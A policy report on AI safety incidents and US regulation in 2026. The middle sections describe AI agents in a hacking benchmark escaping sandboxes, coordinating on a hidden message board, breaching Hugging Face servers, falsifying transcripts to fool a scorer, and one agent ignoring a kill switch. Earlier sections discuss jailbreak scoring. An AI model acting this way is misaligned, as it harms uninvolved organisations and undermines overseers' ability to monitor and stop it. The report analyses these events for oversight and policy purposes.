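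If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before anyone knew of it would have scored highly, but would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

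Under these rules, the outcome of the June dispute would have depended on the first criterion. Officials who accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models would have rated Amazon's jailbreak CJS-0, and any who suspected that the technique could do more would have had to show it. That is a reasonable requirement before taking a product away from its users.

Measuring danger against existing tools makes sense for one model at a time, since blocking an answer achieves little if a rival's model will give it. But if several companies released models with the same dangerous skill at about the same time, each could point to the others and claim a low score, even though attackers had gained a great deal since the previous year. Assessors could avoid this by comparing all new models with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year.

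A common scale also doesn't guarantee that assessors will agree. Software security has long had a standard scoring system for vulnerabilities, yet Claude rated far more of the flaws found under Project Glasswing as high or critical than the software's maintainers did. A developer scoring jailbreaks of its own product would instead have an incentive to keep the scores low, so the scale would work better with assessors from outside the company.

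### What testing before release had missed

The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model came out. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the June 9 release and that the government did not object. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of the launch.

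This is less of a failure than it looks, because the testers were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, and they found none. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one by June 30 either. The company had also said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were inevitable.

No team of testers could have ruled out jailbreaks. A user can phrase a request in endless ways, and the public has far more time than testers do to try them. If one million people each spent a minute looking for a way past the safeguards, they would spend almost 17,000 hours in total, probably more than all the testers combined. Testing before release can remove the easiest and most powerful jailbreaks, but developers and the government also need a plan for the ones that people find afterwards.

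In June, nobody had agreed in advance which findings would justify withdrawing the model, who would decide, or how much time Anthropic would get to fix a problem. So a result that Anthropic regarded as expected looked like an emergency to officials, and they settled the matter by telephone in a day. More testing before June 9 might have caught Amazon's technique, but it would not have prevented the same dispute over the next one.

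Agreeing on such rules would be easier if the government had a power designed for the purpose. Anthropic itself wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Just Security warns that unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but to send more private letters to individual companies without public explanation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI industry was still worried about arbitrary vetting even after the two models returned.

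## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests and training

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, about 700 of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to attack the company. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Until then, policymakers in Washington had argued mainly about people misusing AI models. More incidents came to light over the next three months, and loss of control became a subject for Senate hearings and federal investigators.

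### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, with some safeguards switched off. In each task, an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", as in CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

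Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could break in through the vulnerability involved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to score. On July 8, some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198.

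On July 10 an agent found the access credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the web and shared them. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

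Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed a problem of its own on July 19, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. It said the agents had not affected its customers' data.

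Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Most of the agents in the tests never found the board. Chris Painter, METR's president, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, which would mean that 12% used the board and 7% attacked Hugging Face. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Contact with the other agents probably led them to join, although agents with harder tasks and more time to work were also more likely to find the board. A few agents refused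 to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

### What OpenAI had seen before July

Agents began leaving each other messages on a shared board on May 12, when one asked for a missing file during a training run. Two weeks later, agents reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

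On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

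The June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner, and says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Other employees had already identified the board, so the problem was partly poor communication within the company.

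OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

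### Why the agents attacked

The agents exceeded their instructions, and some noted the problem in their reasoning. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another stopped over a similar concern, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI describes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. It says a main cause was the search for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, says that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. But they had also read that the automated scorer would check how an agent obtained its flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for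 clues about how to fool that check.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check. The agents could have submitted their flags immediately and received credit, so the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI could have reduced the agents' searching for answers by hiding the answers better. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer are more worrying, because they led agents to tamper with the records that people use to supervise them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they saw were small trials in which the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, never people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them, so both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors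 use different records.

Why the models behaved this way is less certain. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During one training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data without permission. Training sometimes rewarded this. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI infers that such rewards encouraged what happened in July. That is plausible, but the investigators did not examine the training and could not run the main model themselves.

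Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that the text noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The amount of material was a bigger problem, because it forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. METR has argued for fuller investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

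### Incidents at other companies and on government sites

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, with some break-ins dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. If a test mistakenly gives an agent access to real companies, the agent may attack one while following its instructions. This failure is simpler than OpenAI's, and testers could prevent it by checking the set-up.

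In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had read public information and had not compromised the government's systems (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Engadget wrote in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the models had "hacked government websites", which goes well beyond what OpenAI acknowledged.

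Anthropic had more incidents in October. According to Engadget, the company's models tried to access sites at several levels of government, and one sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. Meta's models also escaped from test environments during the summer, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that draws on the news agency AFP.

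OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the Hugging Face breach was still the most serious unexpected behaviour his company had seen. Nobody outside the companies knows how many smaller incidents there have been. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many may never become public.

### Whether this was ordinary bad security

Any security team would have recognized much of what went wrong in July. OpenAI let many tests share one set of credentials. Users had left Hugging Face credentials on the open web, and OpenAI's responders let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

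Basic precautions can also stop attackers who use AI. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controlled the utility's equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, holds the laboratories responsible and said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence that the episode was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

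Hundreds of the agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. Better security might have contained them, but it would not explain why they did this. They also found flaws unknown to the software's makers and shared discoveries across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A security team that plans for one intruder at a time could easily underestimate such a group.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold drop in July would have left seven attackers instead of 700, but a single agent was enough to find the 14 credentials.

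### What a check before release would have missed

OpenAI did not plan to release its research prototype, so there was no release date to prompt a review under Executive Order 14409. The company could have asked the government whether the order covered the model, but it had little reason to.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, is a clearer example of the problem. Officials agreed to its wider launch on July 8, the day the agents reached the internet. Within days, copies of the model with reduced safeguards were also running commands on a Hugging Face server and copying private data into a public dataset. A review of the customer version, however thorough, would not have covered the version in OpenAI's own tests.

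Regulators could address this danger by overseeing how developers use models internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout development and closer monitoring of training and testing. Much of that monitoring depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning. When a senator asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form humans could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months," and said one OpenAI model had already produced reasoning in 2025 that was partly not in English and not fully understandable.

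OpenAI has nevertheless made chain-of-thought monitoring central to its response, and now requires it whenever its strongest models use tools in training or tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Three safety researchers raised the same concern in a letter to OpenAI's board after the company fired them, according to Mediafax. OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information without following procedure, and denied that it fires people for raising concerns.

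Security standards for tests would address the problem more directly. They could require separate networks for dangerous tests, working monitors and a named person with the power to stop a run. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because the June 27 alarm was real, this rule would have stopped the run if OpenAI had treated the alert as severe.

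Government testers would need to meet the same standards, because CAISI also runs models with their filters switched off. Any law that requires more testing would lead to more tests of this kind. Without secure facilities, these tests could cause some of the harm that testing before release is meant to prevent.

Requiring developers to report incidents would help outsiders notice a pattern. OpenAI's team noticed around May 26 that an agent had got onto the internet without permission. A law requiring developers to report such access within 15 days would have made the company report it by about June 10, a month before the breach. The report would have helped only if someone had read it and acted. Some current bills and state laws include reporting duties, but the guidance that CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued in October is voluntary.

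Reporting can also make companies less open if they expect to be punished. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware while drafting their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. A compulsory system would reduce that problem for incidents a company already knows about, but the company could still avoid looking for others.

### The companies' pauses

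OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research prototype on July 25. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release. It moved staff to safety and security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*.

Despite a first round of repairs, OpenAI paused again less than a month later. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had bypassed several safeguards and had not responded to a "kill switch". OpenAI halted the affected run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever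 they had access to tools.

At the end of September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Pre-release tests can therefore catch such behaviour, at least when a developer looks for it and is willing to delay release, but withholding a model from customers does not make it safe for the developer to keep using internally.

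Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September that the leading American developers slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, but the Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed it. Amodei may have wanted the developers to coordinate because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals.

### Senators, regulators and courts

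Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI on September 9. He sent Altman 16 questions, set a deadline of October 1 and called the decision to continue testing "reckless", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He claimed that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the outside investigation he cited did not examine when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own technical report supports his accusation better, because it describes the June 27 alert and the advice not to stop.

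Democrats also pressed OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut demanded answers from Altman the same day, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' safety and risks. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Casar had already asked for internal incident logs by August 24 and received only some of them a week later.

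Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing on September 30, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). At the hearing, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, as other manufacturers do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, because criminal intent is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. Under strict liability, a company pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. The Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside Ohm's proposal, since it injured nobody.

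Senators disagreed about whether restrictions would help China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

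The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on the day of the hearing that it was investigating AI companies. It had taken the first steps in that investigation before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

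According to National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, the FTC will probably rely on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. The agency could argue that a developer acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or deceptively by exaggerating its safeguards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson prefers to treat AI as a tool and hold companies responsible for what it does. His example was a tool that follows someone's instructions, which doesn't quite fit an attack that nobody told an agent to carry out.

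State officials have also taken legal action against OpenAI. California subpoenaed the company, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop its work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, and eight state attorneys general sued the company in October under consumer protection laws. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is suing in California for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called that lawsuit "completely without merit".

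Mother Jones dismissed the Senate investigation as "a mild concession" to public opposition, because most bills to regulate AI had not reached a committee vote. The prospects for regulation changed somewhat when Democrats won control of the next Congress. By December 4, lawmakers were discussing mandatory incident reports and a requirement that some companies keep a working "kill switch", according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), but they had not agreed which ideas to put into law.

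## Bills that would require government review before release

Several members of Congress want to bar developers from releasing powerful models until the government has tested them. Their proposals range from a 30-day NSA review to a permanent ban on the most capable systems. None had become law by December 4, 2026, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and intend to take up the subject in January.

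### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the China FIREWALL Act, is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced the American AI Security Act on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

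The bill would direct the Commerce Department to work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models", MeriTalk reported, so much of the detail would come after the bill became law. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The deployment plans matter because a model available only to 50 vetted partners is less dangerous than the same model on public sale.

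The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This task is broader than the classified hacking test under Trump's order, and the NSA would probably need help from CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories.

These dangers are mainly forms of misuse. A model that is good at hacking is also more dangerous if it escapes control, so the review would help somewhat with both kinds of risk. But a review before release would probably have missed the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

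After the review, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it could deploy the model. If the NSA recommended a filter that the developer thought useless, the developer would have to build it or withhold the model. The main exception is that the developer could deploy the model if the government failed to finish the review on time.

### How long a release could wait

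The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The 60-day maximum is twice as long as the early access in Trump's order, but shorter than the 90 days in the draft he declined to sign in May.

The total wait could exceed 60 days. If the NSA took all 60 days and then recommended a change to the safeguards that took the developer three weeks, the release would come 81 days after submission. If the change counted as a substantial modification, the NSA could review the model again for up to 60 days, bringing the total to 141. A wait that long could use up a developer's whole lead over open-weight models. The Commerce Department could prevent this by writing regulations that limited the second review to the change.

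Most waits would probably be much shorter. A developer could submit a nearly finished model and run its own tests during the review, and the NSA would have no reason to spend 60 days on a model that was plainly weak at hacking and biology. For comparison, the government's informal review delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol by 13 days, and the export controls on Claude Fable 5, which followed no timetable, lasted 18 days.

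Release by default protects developers from an agency that never decides. Similarly, under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can go ahead if the government does not act. With AI, a model might be released unexamined because the testers were busy. The deadline could also tempt the NSA to issue a sweeping recommendation on day 59 just to keep control of a model it had not finished testing.

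### An evaluation programme at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They wanted the Energy Department to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers, according to Hawley's announcement (Capitol Releases, 2025). The choice of department makes some sense because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

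The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up an evaluation programme, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. Developers of advanced systems would have to provide information, including details of each system's training and architecture. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

A year of violations would cost at least $365 million. That would ruin a small company, but it is less than 3% of the $13 billion or more that Amazon alone has invested in Anthropic. A leading developer might pay the minimum fine rather than lose customers to a rival, so the deterrent effect would depend largely on how far above the minimum a court set the fine.

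The ban on deployment is a penalty for not cooperating. A company that handed over everything would meet the bill's condition for deployment even if the test results were alarming. Congress Docket's summary of the bill describes the programme's purpose as giving Congress test data on which to base later rules. Collecting data before writing rules is sensible when nobody is sure what a dangerous result looks like, but it would leave the government unable to stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

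Blumenthal complained that AI products "often lack basic due diligence and testing", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The events of July gave the two senators a stronger argument. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on S. 2938. In their letter, they cited the swarms of agents that had broken into other people's systems and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The House was about to leave for six weeks, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that it would do nothing about AI before the election.

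### The Senate negotiators' draft

A second Senate proposal involved more powerful lawmakers. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed the bill's terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would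 run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty could cover more than a review at release. If the final text covered a company's own tests, the secretary could ask OpenAI, months before any product was ready, how it kept its agents in their sandboxes. The drawback is that nobody knows yet which steps are reasonable for a technology this new, and companies might learn that they had done too little only when officials or a court told them.

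The talks moved more slowly than people in Washington expected. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had published no text when Stan wrote four days later. By mid-October the three senators had drafted a bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

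### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, thinks review alone would be too weak. When he announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar on September 23, he said, "You hit the brakes." The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means a system able to outperform people at most intellectual work. It would also temporarily halt development of certain advanced models and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

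The new department would license the development and distribution of advanced models that met certain technical requirements, and each model would need its approval before deployment. It could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit their intellectual property.

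The ban may cover systems closer to today's than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without authorisation in July, and press reports described another OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" in September. Companies might already be operating banned systems if any one of these abilities is enough to meet the definition, but the ban would affect few or no systems today if a system must have all of them and more.

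Under a ban on development, unlike a ban on release, a developer may also commit the offence before it knows what its model can do, since it often learns this only by building and testing the model. The licence and the temporary halt partly address this, because officials would examine a company's plans before training began. But those officials would have to guess what the model could do, much as Biden's officials did when they relied on computing power.

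| | American AI Security Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA | Energy Department | Under negotiation | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| What triggers review | First release, or deployment after substantial changes | Deployment of an advanced system | Release of a model with the most advanced capabilities | Development or release of qualifying advanced models |
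| Time limit | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Power to block | Yes, until the developer carries out recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Only if the developer does not comply | Yes, but the company can go to court | Yes, with a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Penalty | None reported | At least $1 million a day | None reported | Up to 20 years in prison, fines and forfeiture |
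| Status | In two House committees | Introduced in 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 | Drafted by mid-October 2026 | In committee |

### Whether the law should compel developers

Gottheimer's main argument is that voluntary testing cannot protect national security, because the company that most needs testing may decline it. Experience so far only modestly supports this, since five leading developers have agreed to CAISI's tests and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol when officials asked. But a company that has cooperated for years could still refuse when testing matters most.

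Competition is a better argument for requiring review by law. A developer that waits 60 days while its rival does not may lose customers, so even a company that wants more testing has a reason to keep it short. A law that made every developer wait would remove most of that disadvantage.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forced Fable 5 offline in June with a private letter, although there was no licensing law. Even a company that dislikes regulation would find a review that covers named dangers and lasts a fixed number of days easier to accept than another such letter.

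#### Staff and secrecy

Mandatory review would add a lot of work for agencies that are short of staff, as CAISI already is. The NSA is much bigger, but its specialists who could review models are also needed to break into foreign networks.

If the NSA could review three models at once and took the full 60 days for each, it could finish about 18 reviews a year. If developers submitted 30 new models and substantial updates a year, about 12 would be released unreviewed under Gottheimer's default. With no default, they would wait in a queue that grew every year. The agency could do better by giving most models a quick first test and saving the long reviews for the few that performed well on dangerous tasks.

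Private testers could do some of the work. Gottheimer accepts that they can help developers assess models but says they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances for nuclear or intelligence matters. His argument about capacity is weaker, since private organisations and the British government have done much of the best published testing, and Congress could pay private testers to do more.

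Gottheimer also wants more money for CISA, which helps hospitals and utilities defend themselves. On November 12, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, $77 million more than the year before. The money would not pay for NSA reviews, but a review that found a dangerous hacking skill in a model would do little good unless hospitals got help preparing for it.

#### China

Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trump has argued that China's leader will do nothing to hinder AI, and Senator Joni Ernst made a similar argument at the Hugging Face hearing. Gottheimer replies that review would let America "win the race the right way".

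The effect of a review law depends on whether it delays release or development. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could keep training its next model while the NSA examined the last one. If it finished a model every four months and each spent 60 days in review, every model would reach the public 60 days late, but the delay would not grow. The company would lose some revenue, which could slow its research a little. If development halted instead, Chinese developers who were four months behind and kept going at the same pace would catch up in four months. Sanders responds that the United States should seek international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence, so his bill would depend heavily on diplomacy.

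Critics who worry about the American lead could also look at chip exports. The administration objects to slowing American companies, yet by May 11 its Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipments of one of its advanced chips to China. If all the approved chips had shipped, they would probably have helped Chinese developers more than a two-month delay to American products would.

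Congress cannot make Chinese developers submit their open-weight models, so reviewing American ones would mainly buy defenders a few months to prepare.

#### Which models to cover

A compute threshold set in law will become outdated. Sara Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds applies more strongly to statutes than to executive orders, because Congress is much slower to amend a statute than a president is to revise an order.

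In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a bill on testing models before public release, which would also establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The bill sets no numerical threshold. It covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so. The provision on modification would include models whose dangerous skills are hidden behind safeguards. Because coverage depends on what a model can do, a developer may not know whether the law applies until someone has tested the model.

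The Senate negotiators would apparently define covered models as the "most advanced" ones, which causes a different problem. This definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it drops models that are no longer among the most advanced. It could miss an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which was behind the best American models at hacking but which anyone could run without supervision. A definition based on what a model can do handles that case better.

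#### Large companies and political favours

Licensing tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers and can wait for approval. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI risks to get rules that favour it. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, announced a new caucus in September partly to give small AI businesses a voice in writing federal rules.

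The worry seems overdone for models built from scratch, since only rich companies can pay for a frontier training run. It is more serious for a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's powerful open-weight model. If the firm's version counted as a substantially modified covered model, a company of 20 people might face the same 60-day wait as Google. Regulators could exempt changes that add no dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to check each change.

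Officials could also use review to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress fears this under the voluntary scheme, and a compulsory one would give officials more power to abuse. An official who disliked a company could ask for the extension every time, or recommend changes that would spoil the product. Gottheimer's deadline limits such delays much better than it limits harmful recommendations.

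Courts offer more protection, but how much depends on who has to go to them. Under the Senate negotiators' draft, the government could block a model and the company would then have to sue. Anthropic's draft bill, which it confirmed in October, would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The model would also have to pose an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would take the case to the federal district court in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

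These conditions would have made the June action against Fable 5 very difficult. The reported jailbreak produced answers that weaker models could also give, so Lutnick would probably have struggled to show a judge an imminent danger on the required scale. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in the rule, but that doesn't make it a bad rule. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill built mainly on outside audits. A judge could probably hear an urgent case within a day or two, so delay is a smaller weakness than the high threshold. A model that helped criminals carry out hundreds of ordinary extortions might never meet that threshold.

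#### Free speech

A law that forbids publication until an official approves is also open to the kind of First Amendment challenge that Bullock raised about the June letter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and must itself go to court to keep a film from the public.

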